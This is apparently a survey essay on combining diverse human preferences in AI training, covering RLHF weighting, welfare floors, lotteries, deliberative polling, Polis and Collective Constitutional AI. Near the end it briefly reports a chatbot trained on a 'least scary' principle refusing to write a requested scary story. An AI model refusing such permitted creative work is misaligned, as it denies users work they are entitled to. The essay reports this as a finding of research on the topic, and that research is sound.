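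Standard reward models don't maximise this average, as the Pell Grant example showed. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) traces the problem to how the standard method weights people. Under certain assumptions about the replies, the method recovers a weighted average of everyone's preferences, in which a person's weight is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that they choose a given reply. Someone who chooses at 50–50 has a weight of 0.25, while someone who is 99% sure has a weight of about 0.01. The person who is 99% sure still has some influence, because the small weight multiplies a much stronger preference, but hating a reply ten times as much would add almost nothing to that influence. The paper's conclusion that the method ignores the people who care most is therefore slightly overstated.

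The sign estimator fits only the direction of each majority and ignores its size. It looks for scores that rank as many pairs as possible the way people chose. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who likes a reply less than average, someone else likes it more than average by the same amount.

In a test on 200 simulated people, played by a language model using real survey answers, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs on which the two disagreed from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. But preferences are far from symmetric in the case that matters most to a minority. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a large amount, yet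 the option wins 51% of comparisons however large the loss. The sign estimator follows the majority on each pair, so it too would choose the harmful option.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average welfare a system can lose in this way. Halpern and colleagues explain that this measure, called *distortion*, is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the system delivers, in the worst case consistent with people's comparisons. If everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, distortion depends on *η*, a number describing how sharply people's choices follow their rewards. For large *η*, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about *η*/2. Standard reward-model training, without the penalty for drifting from the old model, has a worst-case distortion of at least about *η*, and possibly as much as some multiple of *η*².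 If *η* is 20, the best method might deliver only a tenth of the achievable welfare, and the standard one a twentieth or less.

Sharper choices make matters worse because they hide how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose *η* is 20, 58 people gain 0.1 from telling the family, and 42 people gain 1 from silence. The 58 choose telling 88% of the time and the 42 almost never do, so telling wins 51% of comparisons. Yet silence is worth 0.42 on average and telling only 0.058. If *η* were 1, the 58 would choose telling only 52% of the time and the 42 would choose silence 73% of the time, so silence would win.

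Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the inconsistency in people's choices to recover their average reward. They consider direct methods, which train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and assume that one representative of each type of user judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that all of them choose reply B, divided by the chance that all choose reply A, is *e* raised to the sum of their reward differences (B minus A). Suppose B's reward is 1 higher than A's for each of two types, and A's is 3 higher than B's for a third. All three choose B in 2.5% of trials and A in 6.9%. When they agree, they therefore choose A 73% of the time, and A has the higher average reward even though most types prefer B.

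This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which in the example is more than 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct method in a broad class must discard all the disagreements to find the policy with the best average. Developers can keep the data by fitting a reward model to each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. With either approach, they have to know who gave which answer, and the mathematics holds only if people's answers vary as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

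### Protecting whoever does worst

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the worst-off rule to groups of annotators. Its algorithm sorts people into groups by alternating between two steps. It fits a reward model to each group's choices, then reassigns each annotator to the group whose model predicts their choices best. Developers then train one language model *π* to achieve

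max over *π* of min over *i* of E[*r*ᵢ(*y*)],

where *r*ᵢ is group *i*'s reward model and *y* is a reply that *π* writes. They also apply the usual penalty for drifting from the old model. A minority gets strong influence over one shared system, whatever its size. Everyone else pays for this, because the rule would accept a large loss for 99 people to secure a tiny gain for the one who is worst off.

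Nash welfare, which multiplies the values people place on a reply, is a compromise between this rule and the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both replies average 2. For two people, one from each half, the product is 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the first, which is worth the same to everyone.

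Nash welfare and the worst-off rule both depend on where zero is on each person's reward scale, which comparisons don't reveal. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes neither that person's choices nor the ranking of replies by average reward, but the person may no longer be the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, as a result, only weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, which excludes both Nash welfare and the worst-off rule.

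Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a baseline. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure each person's welfare as a gain or loss relative to a system that picks between replies at random, so any constant cancels out. They then maximise average welfare subject to a floor for each person. The designer might require that nobody does worse than under random choice, or that nobody loses more than a set fraction of what they could have gained. Mathematically, a floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged. Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone gives the worst-off rule.

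In the dispute between the seventy and the thirty, random choice means telling half of the time, so a floor set at what each group would get from random choice forces an even split. A floor is less restrictive if the system handles many kinds of decisions, because the thirty could lose on falls, win on drinking, and still do better overall than under random choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies. Maximising average welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choice did. Floors limited these losses as designed. Average welfare fell as the floors rose, mostly because satisfying a small number of people's preferences made everybody else much worse off.

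A developer can also protect minorities by ranking replies pessimistically, using a low percentile of each reply's scores instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning makes this possible by predicting a spread of scores for each reply. Suppose telling the family scores 1 with seventy people and −2 with thirty, while telling the doctor scores 0 with everyone. Telling the family has the higher average, at 0.1. But at the 20th percentile it scores −2, so a developer who ranks replies that way will choose telling the doctor. The thirty influence the one shared answer because they make up more than 20% of the people. A group of fifteen would have had no influence, however strongly it felt, so the choice of percentile determines how large a minority must be to affect the result.

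### Giving the minority a share of the answers

Random dictatorship gives each group a share of the answers equal to its share of the population. Reporting honestly is also your best strategy, because your report matters only if the system draws your name, and then you want it to be accurate. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have nevertheless found the method unattractive, since it leaves much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. For example, the system could call one patient's family but not that of another patient in identical circumstances.

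The method also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If 99 people slightly prefer that the system tell and one patient would lose his home if it did, the system tells 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in average welfare in such cases has no upper limit, though the losses were moderate in the four sets of real choices they examined.

RLHF comes close to random dictatorship under some conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if people's preferences depend on known features, and users ask the same questions that annotators judged, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as letting a randomly drawn annotator decide each answer. This assumes that the system chooses replies with the probabilities the reward model assigns. If developers make it favour high-scoring replies more strongly, the 30% share shrinks quickly, as it did in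 the earlier example, where the system promised silence in only one conversation in seventy.

Maximal lotteries also allow the system to vary its answers. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the possible replies so that people prefer the reply it draws at least as often as one drawn using any other probabilities. If one reply beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it, so even a 49% minority gets no weight. In the dispute where 55% wanted to phone the daughter, 45% wanted silence, and telling the doctor was the compromise, a maximal lottery would always select phoning the daughter. The Borda-like ranking of a standard reward model would have selected telling the doctor.

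The lottery splits probability among the answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. If there are three equal groups, and two-to-one majorities prefer daughter to doctor, doctor to silence, and silence to daughter, the lottery gives each option a one-third chance. With groups of 40, 35 and 25 people, the probabilities become 50% for the daughter, 20% for the doctor and 30% for silence, because each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. These probabilities don't match the share of people who put each option first.

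Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. Developers train the model to write replies that people would prefer to those of any rival model, usually by making it compete against versions of itself:

max over *π* of min over *π*′ of P(people prefer *π*'s reply to *π*′'s).

Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about *η*/2, so it protects average welfare better than standard training does. But a model trained this way would still tell the family in the 58–42 case, because telling wins most comparisons.

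In 2025, Halpern, Micha and colleagues proposed another way to divide the answers between a majority and a minority. They fit a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of replies, the weighted share of models that rank one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it, a property called pairwise calibration. If 30% of people prefer a reply, models with 30% of the total weight rank it higher. The developer can then draw a model at random for each conversation, which gives the minority a share of the answers, or let each user choose a model, which may give the minority a model that fits its preferences.

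The method doesn't require anyone to sort people into groups, but the models may not correspond to real people. Suppose 30% of people object to reports about drinking and 30% object to reports about falls. A set with one model that objects to both would match the data, and so would a set with two models that object to one each. If the comparisons are anonymous, nobody can tell whether the same people object to both or two separate groups object to one each.

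Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for tasks such as identifying toxic comments. Their system learns to predict how each individual annotator would label an item. A developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example four patients, four relatives and four nurses. The system then fills the seats with annotators from those groups and predicts the jury's verdict.

Jury learning gives dissenters seats on a jury, but the jury still reaches one verdict. If the system drew twelve jurors at random from the care survey, objectors would hold a majority in only about 3% of juries. If the developer reserved five of the twelve seats for objectors, the other seven jurors would outvote them every time. Jury learning makes the weights visible and lets the developer change them, but it guarantees the thirty objectors nothing unless the developer gives them enough seats to win.

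### Who could abuse a guarantee?

Any rule that depends on the strength of people's preferences gives them a reason to misreport it. The thirty can gain by overstating how much they value silence under average welfare, and by understating it under the worst-off rule. For example, if silence is worth 1 to each of them but they report only a third, the worst-off rule will keep the system quiet in 75% of conversations instead of 50%. Neither lie helps them under Nash welfare in this dispute, though other lies might work when there are more options.

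Developers could use rules that ignore strength of preference, such as random dictatorship, but then the patient who would lose his home has no more influence than someone with a mild opinion. They could also infer strength from how consistently people choose instead of asking, but a strategic annotator can choose consistently on purpose. The better defence is probably that paid annotators have little to gain by exaggerating.

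People who report their preferences honestly can cause problems too. Cederborg's fanatics gained bargaining power because they wanted others to suffer. A rule that protects the worst off would make concessions to a person who is miserable unless others are harmed. Floors limit these concessions because the intended victims have floors too. But anyone who thinks the fanatics deserve no concessions has to exclude their wish before aggregation, because no formula in this section does so.

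Group guarantees also depend on who draws the groups. Suppose that 25 of the thirty objectors mildly prefer silence and five would lose their homes. If the developer treats the thirty as one group, the five are averaged in with the rest, and the group may count as well off. If the five are a separate group, their preferences may determine the answer for everyone under the worst-off rule. Sorting people by their choices avoids relying on categories such as age or religion, but somebody still has to decide how many groups to look for. When Aouad and colleagues used the sorting algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF to estimate average preferences, two groups worked better than one, but three or five worked less well. Floors for individuals avoid this problem but require enough answers from each person to estimate what they want.

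Another suggestion is to give each person their own model. This works for preferences about the length and tone of responses, although Halpern and colleagues note the worry that it could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think. It fails for the call to the daughter. If her assistant follows her preferences and her father's follows his, one would report the drinking and the other would conceal it, but the family would still either know or not know. A lottery between the two models would settle each case, but the loser would have to live with the whole result rather than 30% of it.

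*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, answers doubts about using voting theory in AI training by pointing out that developers can't avoid the questions it studies. Developers must decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Decades of research in voting theory have shown which properties a rule can and can't have together, so developers who use it can at least know what they are giving up. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar reply to the charge that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them. They argue that RLHF already sets weights through the choice of annotators, and already distributes harm among people, without anyone having to say so.

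That is a good reason to make the choice openly, but it doesn't determine which rule to choose. A designer who wants the thirty to have a proportional say will prefer random dictatorship or pairwise calibration, and one who wants to prevent serious harm will prefer floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should decide. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone could reconcile conflicting values, and suggest that the people concerned may also need ways to debate them.

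## What does deliberative polling do with people who still disagree?

Deliberative polling lets people argue about a question at length without requiring them to settle it. If thirty people in the care survey oppose telling the family about a patient's drinking, a weekend of discussion might leave twenty objectors or forty, and the organisers would publish either number. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the precautions organisers take between the first survey and the last. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing for balance and accuracy. The organisers assign participants to small groups at random, and moderators bring up the arguments on each side without hinting at their own views. Each group agrees on the questions it will put to the experts. Participants then answer the original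 questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

Some polls add a questionnaire when people arrive, as Fishkin and Luskin did in a European poll. This can show whether people had already changed their minds at home.

Deliberative polls have people discuss policies in small groups because ordinary polls, according to Stanford, record surface impressions of headlines. Someone whose opinion is one among millions has little reason to study a policy, but in a group of a dozen her opinion matters more, and she will have to explain it to people who disagree.

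The groups in a deliberative poll have to agree on their questions but not on an answer. In a citizens' jury, up to two dozen people try to reach a consensus on what to recommend, so a juror who keeps objecting hinders the group. A deliberative poll has no show of hands, because Fishkin and colleagues want to measure each person's opinion without pressure to go along with the crowd. Participants give their opinions in questionnaires, which will also show any consensus they reach.

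The control group helps to separate real changes of mind from unstable answers. Suppose 100 people are polled on the care AI and the result is 70 to 30 in favour both before and after the discussion, but 24 people have switched sides, twelve in each direction. Eighteen people objected both times. If 10% of the control group also switched, without hearing any arguments, about ten of the 24 switches may be ordinary wavering. None of this is visible in the totals, so organisers who want to know which objections lasted through the discussion also need to publish how individuals moved.

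Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. A procedure that extrapolates what a dissenter would think if she had more facts could therefore produce a different answer from one in which she argues with people on the other side.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States gathered in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. All but three participants stayed to the end. They met in groups of about 13 and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

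Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Within each party, most members who took a position were on the same side of the scale as that extreme group. The table shows average ratings for six of these proposals.

| Proposal | Republicans, before | Republicans, after | Democrats, before | Democrats, after |
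| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resettle fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

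Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. Republican support for resettling fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%, while opinions in the control group barely changed.

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals by the researchers' count, but they still disagreed about most of them. Averaged over all 26, the gap between the parties' mean ratings fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. On 17 proposals, the two means were still on opposite sides of the midpoint, and on the Green New Deal the gap widened slightly.

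Republicans moved more than Democrats on immigration, while Democrats moved more on several expensive proposals, partly because they worried about the national debt. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, though this doesn't rule out a slanted briefing.

Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was expected, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so even random changes would look like moderation. But the researchers compared these participants with people in the control group who also started at the ends, and the participants' convergence was still significant on every proposal.

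Participants also came to like the other party better. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings rose most among participants who had taken extreme positions most often.

The researchers surveyed both groups three more times in late 2020, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects had faded by then, but participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's. People can evidently change their minds again after they go home, so the preferences they give in the second questionnaire aren't final.

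### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Deliberation can help a group reach a decision without making the group less divided. In the earlier example of a voting cycle, three equal groups ranked telling the daughter, telling the doctor and staying silent, and every option lost to another by two to one. Suppose the participants start to see these options as points on a line, from telling nobody, through telling the doctor, to telling the daughter. Group C ranked silence first, the daughter second and the doctor last, which doesn't fit the line because the doctor lies between the two options the group preferred. If its members decide that they object more the closer to home the news gets, they will swap their last two choices.

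| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Daughter | Doctor | Silence |
| B | Doctor | Silence | Daughter |
| C | Silence | Doctor | Daughter |

There is no longer a cycle, because telling the doctor beats each alternative by two to one. But nobody has changed their first choice, so the groups are as evenly split as before.

Preferences like these are called single-peaked. Everyone has a favourite somewhere on a shared line and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, some option then beats all the others:

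1. Arrange the voters by where their favourites fall on the line, and find the voter in the middle.
2. Compare her favourite with any option to its right. She prefers her own favourite, and so does everyone whose favourite is the same as hers or further left. Together they are a majority.
3. The same argument works for any option to the left, so her favourite beats every rival.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this pattern, using thirteen issues from nine deliberative polls. For each issue, the researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points overall, and by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On average, it did not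 rise on the three most prominent issues, such as whether Australia should become a republic, probably because people had already discussed them a good deal.

Participants generally didn't move closer to agreeing on an answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding up the results, which gives 1 if everybody has the same favourite. The total rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell.

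One of the polls asked 132 residents of the New Haven area how far their towns should share property-tax revenue, with options ranging from full local control to sharing required by the state. After discussion, the share of people whose rankings were consistent with arranging the options along a single line rose from 52% to 80%, while a measure of agreement on the best option fell from 0.32 to 0.31. In a poll for a Texas electricity company, 72% of participants with a recorded first choice favoured conservation before the discussion, but only 35% did afterwards. Much of the original consensus may have come from people who hadn't yet thought about the alternatives.

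The discussion itself seems to have caused most of the change. Half of the New Haven participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first, and in both groups the rankings on taxes became more orderly mainly during the discussion of taxes. The effect was also larger among people who knew more facts at the end of a poll (15 points, compared with 5 for the rest). List and colleagues take this as evidence that participants weren't just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

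When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Single-peaked preferences protect a dissenter from this, because whatever the order, she loses to an option that most people prefer to hers. If the group picks the middle voter's favourite, nobody can gain by misreporting their own, whereas people can gain by misreporting when their preference vectors are averaged.

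In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy use computer simulations to argue that the usual account of this effect needs qualifying. Another question is who chooses the line. Someone in group C might have a good reason for putting the doctor last, such as that a medical record lasts longer than a family row. He disagrees with the others about what is at stake, and no position on their line represents him. After deliberation, a fifth of the New Haven participants still had rankings that didn't fit the best line, and they weren't necessarily confused.

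### Does discussion make dissenters give in?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes, which he calls the law of group polarization. In Fishkin and colleagues' summary, this has two causes: a group that already leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members compare themselves with one another and move towards the view that wins approval. In a group of 13 from the care survey, about four people would object to telling the family, and both pressures would work against them. Deliberative polls try to counter the first pressure with balanced materials and the second with confidential questionnaires.

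*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, looks for such pressures in 21 deliberative polls. It scores people's attitudes from 0 to 1 and examines 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue.

| Effect | What it means | How often it happened | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homogenisation | Opinions within the group become less spread out | 60% of cases | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
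| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45% of cases | Average moved 0.022 *away* from the extreme |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards where its male, better-educated or richer members began | Just under half of cases | Between 0.015 away from them and 0.008 towards them |

Only homogenisation happened more often than not, and it was slight. On a yes-or-no question, a fall of 0.013 in the standard deviation is roughly equivalent to a 70–30 split becoming 73–27. In a group of 100, about three of the thirty objectors would have changed sides, some of them perhaps because they heard a good argument. The average change is small, but in some groups a lone objector may still have given in.

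The average participant's attitude shifted by about 0.2 on the scale, so the small effects don't mean that people ignored the discussion. These shifts mostly didn't bring group members closer together. Luskin and colleagues conclude that people were mainly weighing the arguments, because seeking approval would have produced much more homogenisation, polarisation and domination. Careless answers could also explain the lack of a pattern, because random errors favour no side. But those errors would largely cancel out across a whole sample, and a sample's average attitude typically moved by about 0.09, which is too much for carelessness alone to explain.

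Jachimowicz and Puppe's *Deliberation in group decisions* reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. They had groups play a dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. They compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, and decisions by median vote with unanimous ones. They found that deliberation moderated people's preferences, although others had expected it to polarise them.

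None of this shows that ordinary conversation is safe for dissenters. Luskin and colleagues point out that most everyday discussions are among similar people who know little about the issue and avoid subjects they disagree on. A family meeting about the patient's drinking would have no moderator, and everyone would know how he had voted.

### People who weren't in the room

Participants in a deliberative poll state their own preferences, but the organisers use the results to infer the preferences of people who did not take part. Fishkin and colleagues want to know what the public "would" think if it had the time and opportunity to consider an issue in depth.

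Luskin and colleagues go further and assume that each person has a "full-consideration attitude", the one she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They say nobody can ever know this attitude, and they use it only to define what counts as a distortion. This idea closely resembles the fully informed self that philosophers have used to define a person's good, and it has the same problem if a person's final view depends on which argument she hears first.

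Among Republicans who went to Dallas, 65% arrived wanting the country to take fewer refugees and 34% left wanting that, so at least 31 of every 65 who arrived with that view gave it up. The poll results don't show whether a particular Republican who holds the view but didn't go would have changed his mind, so nobody can use them to show that his present opinion is a mistake he would drop. He hasn't consented to the result either, because what he would have said after a weekend in Dallas is at best hypothetical consent.

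The inference is still much easier to check than an AI's prediction of humanity's extrapolated wishes. Another team can invite a new random sample and see whether its opinions move in the same direction. The organisers can also publish the control group's answers beside the participants', so officials see both what people think now and what similar people thought after discussion. If the two differ, officials must decide how much weight to give each, but they can't claim that the public already holds the considered view.

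A sample also leaves out anyone who isn't eligible for it. America in One Room included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, although one proposal would have forced them to leave the country before applying to return. Some participants spoke about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Similarly, a random sample of the public might include nobody who drinks alone at home with a care robot watching. Random selection represents each opinion in proportion to how common it is, without giving extra seats to the people with the most to lose.

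### Deliberation about AI

Companies and governments have begun to use similar methods to ask people about AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab while Rose worked there. The forums have since grown into a joint effort by several companies to ask people around the world how AI companies should design their technology.

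In May 2026, the California Governor's Office invited every resident to tell the state how AI was affecting work and the economy (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The programme, Engaged California, had already run two smaller pilots. According to its *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the questionnaire closed on 2 July, small-group discussions followed, and a report summarising the responses was due later in the year.

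Unlike in Fishkin's method, anyone could fill in the questionnaire, so the people who did may not resemble the rest of the state. Jeffery Marino, who founded the programme, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design it, said in the Los Angeles Times that a random and representative group would hold the later discussions by video. The two sets of answers therefore shouldn't go into a single total.

Marino and Weinberg argue that ordinary surveys reduce disagreement to an average, while good deliberation brings it out. They cite California, where half of Bay Area residents say AI has already reshaped their careers, but majorities elsewhere in the state say it hasn't affected their jobs. Women are also much more likely than men to fear that AI will harm them economically.

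The programme's first pilot, on recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires, is the best guide to what officials do with such disagreement. More than 900 people affected by the fires made over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and produced what Marino and Weinberg call a consensus action plan. They say the plan is already influencing decisions about burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. They don't say in their article how many participants opposed these measures, or what officials did about the objections. Marino and Weinberg also have an interest in the programme's success, though they say outside scholars evaluate each round.

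*California wants to hear from you on AI*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation, tells residents that their answers will help to shape what the state does next. AB 2103 would make the programme permanent, and its author hopes it will help to generate "actionable recommendations", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Recommendations are useful to a government that has to act, but they can easily leave out the people who opposed them. Marino and Weinberg list taxing the AI industry among the choices for Californians to weigh against protecting the state's lead in developing the technology. If participants favoured a tax by 55 to 45, a list of recommendations might record only that they wanted one. Publishing the vote and the objectors' reasons beside the recommendation would show legislators that 45% still opposed the tax after hearing the case for it.

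## Can software write or predict a collective view without losing the dissenters?

Software can collect opinions from many more people than a deliberative poll, which can include only as many as its organisers can brief and seat. Some programs do little more than count votes in an unusual way, while others predict what people would say without asking them. The more a program infers, the harder it may be for someone it has misrepresented to notice the mistake and correct it.

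### Counting agreement group by group

Polis is an online survey tool in which participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The software places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then sorts them into opinion groups by their position.

In The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the nonprofit behind Polis explains how to rank the statements. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, and it multiplies these probabilities together:

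consensus(*s*) = ∏ over groups *g* of P(agree | *g*, *s*)

It estimates each probability as (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), which gives one half if nobody in the group has voted. Suppose the hundred people in the care survey use Polis, and the software sorts them into group A, with 90 people, and group B, with 10. The table shows how four statements would score.

| Who doesn't agree | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Total agreement | Score |
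| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten members of B | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.08 |
| Ten members of A | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0.81 |
| One member of A | 89 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 99% | 0.90 |
| A fifth of each group | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.60 |

The first score is 91/92 × 1/12, or about 0.08. If ten objectors form their own group, a statement that everyone else supports can score well below one that twice as many people reject. Ten objectors scattered through group A lower the score far less, and a single objector in A lowers it only from 0.91 to 0.90.

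The ten members of B have this power because they vote alike on many statements. The software sorts people by their whole voting record, so the thirty who object to telling the family about a patient's drinking may not form a group. If they agree with everyone else about medicine reminders and cameras, the software will probably spread them across the map and count their votes as thirty separate objections. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the scores can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups. The formula also ignores how strongly people feel, and a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

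Participants can check some of this themselves. Polis shows them where they stand on the map and which statements are typical of each group, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*. An objector in group A would see that the software had grouped her with people who disagree with her about drinking. She couldn't move herself to another group, but she could write a statement that expressed her view better and see who agreed with it.

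### A constitution made of what both groups liked

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, in which an AI judges replies against a written list of principles called a "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team drew up a second constitution from the votes of 1,002 American adults and trained a model on it.

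The participants wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because their model could not report anything. The makers of the care AI would have needed to keep it.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85% support in each group, or with 72% in one if the other was unanimous. So even if everyone in the larger group supported a statement, 28% of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could keep it out.

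*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", because the principles that most participants chose would govern. The objection is only half right, because a minority concentrated in one group could block a principle, which it couldn't have done under simple majority rule. But no minority could get its own principle adopted.

Blocking a principle also leaves its subject undecided. Huang and colleagues left two rival statements out of the constitution because the two groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individuals' rights and preferences, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty first. Both were among 21 examples the researchers had written to start the voting. They had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, and only one of those eight, about conspiracy theories,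 has a clear counterpart in the constitution.

Suppose the care survey produced one group of seventy who all want the AI to tell the family and another of thirty who all want it to keep quiet. "Tell the family" would score 0.03 and "keep quiet" 0.01, so the constitution would contain neither. The AI would still have to do one or the other when the patient drank. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles up to the model. The dissenters' votes would therefore prevent a rule, but the AI's choice would depend on other parts of its training that nobody voted on.

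Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about how to apply it. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful", which the researchers turned into the instruction "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone can want an AI to be respectful without wanting it to choose the more respectful reply from every pair. Another principle was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it refused, whereas a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. A participant who likes horror stories might have agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary without expecting it to refuse to write them.

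The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every part of the American political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Training on what both groups liked seems to have produced a model that avoided subjects on which they differ.

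Huang and colleagues published the constitution and the anonymised votes, so a participant could look for a principle she disliked and see how people had voted on the statements behind it. She couldn't vote on the finished wording. Apart from the examples the researchers gave, she also couldn't tell from the constitution which of her views they had left out for lack of consensus.

### Inferring rules from rankings

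Other projects infer more from each answer. In *Chain of Alignment*, a method published in 2024, the public agrees on broad objectives and experts write rules meant to achieve them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each of them between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec's rules.

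OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the Spec four times out of five. It could also mean that 800 people agreed 90% of the time and the other 200 only 40% of the time, in which case a fifth of the participants mostly rejected it.

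OpenAI used two methods to turn the gaps into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported those changes. The researcher inferred, for example, that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

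The exercise dealt only with preferences that the participants shared. OpenAI says their disagreements are important and may reveal cultural divides that no single default could satisfy, but it leaves them to future research. It suggests that this research could define several defaults for people with different values, which would represent dissenters separately instead of averaging them in.

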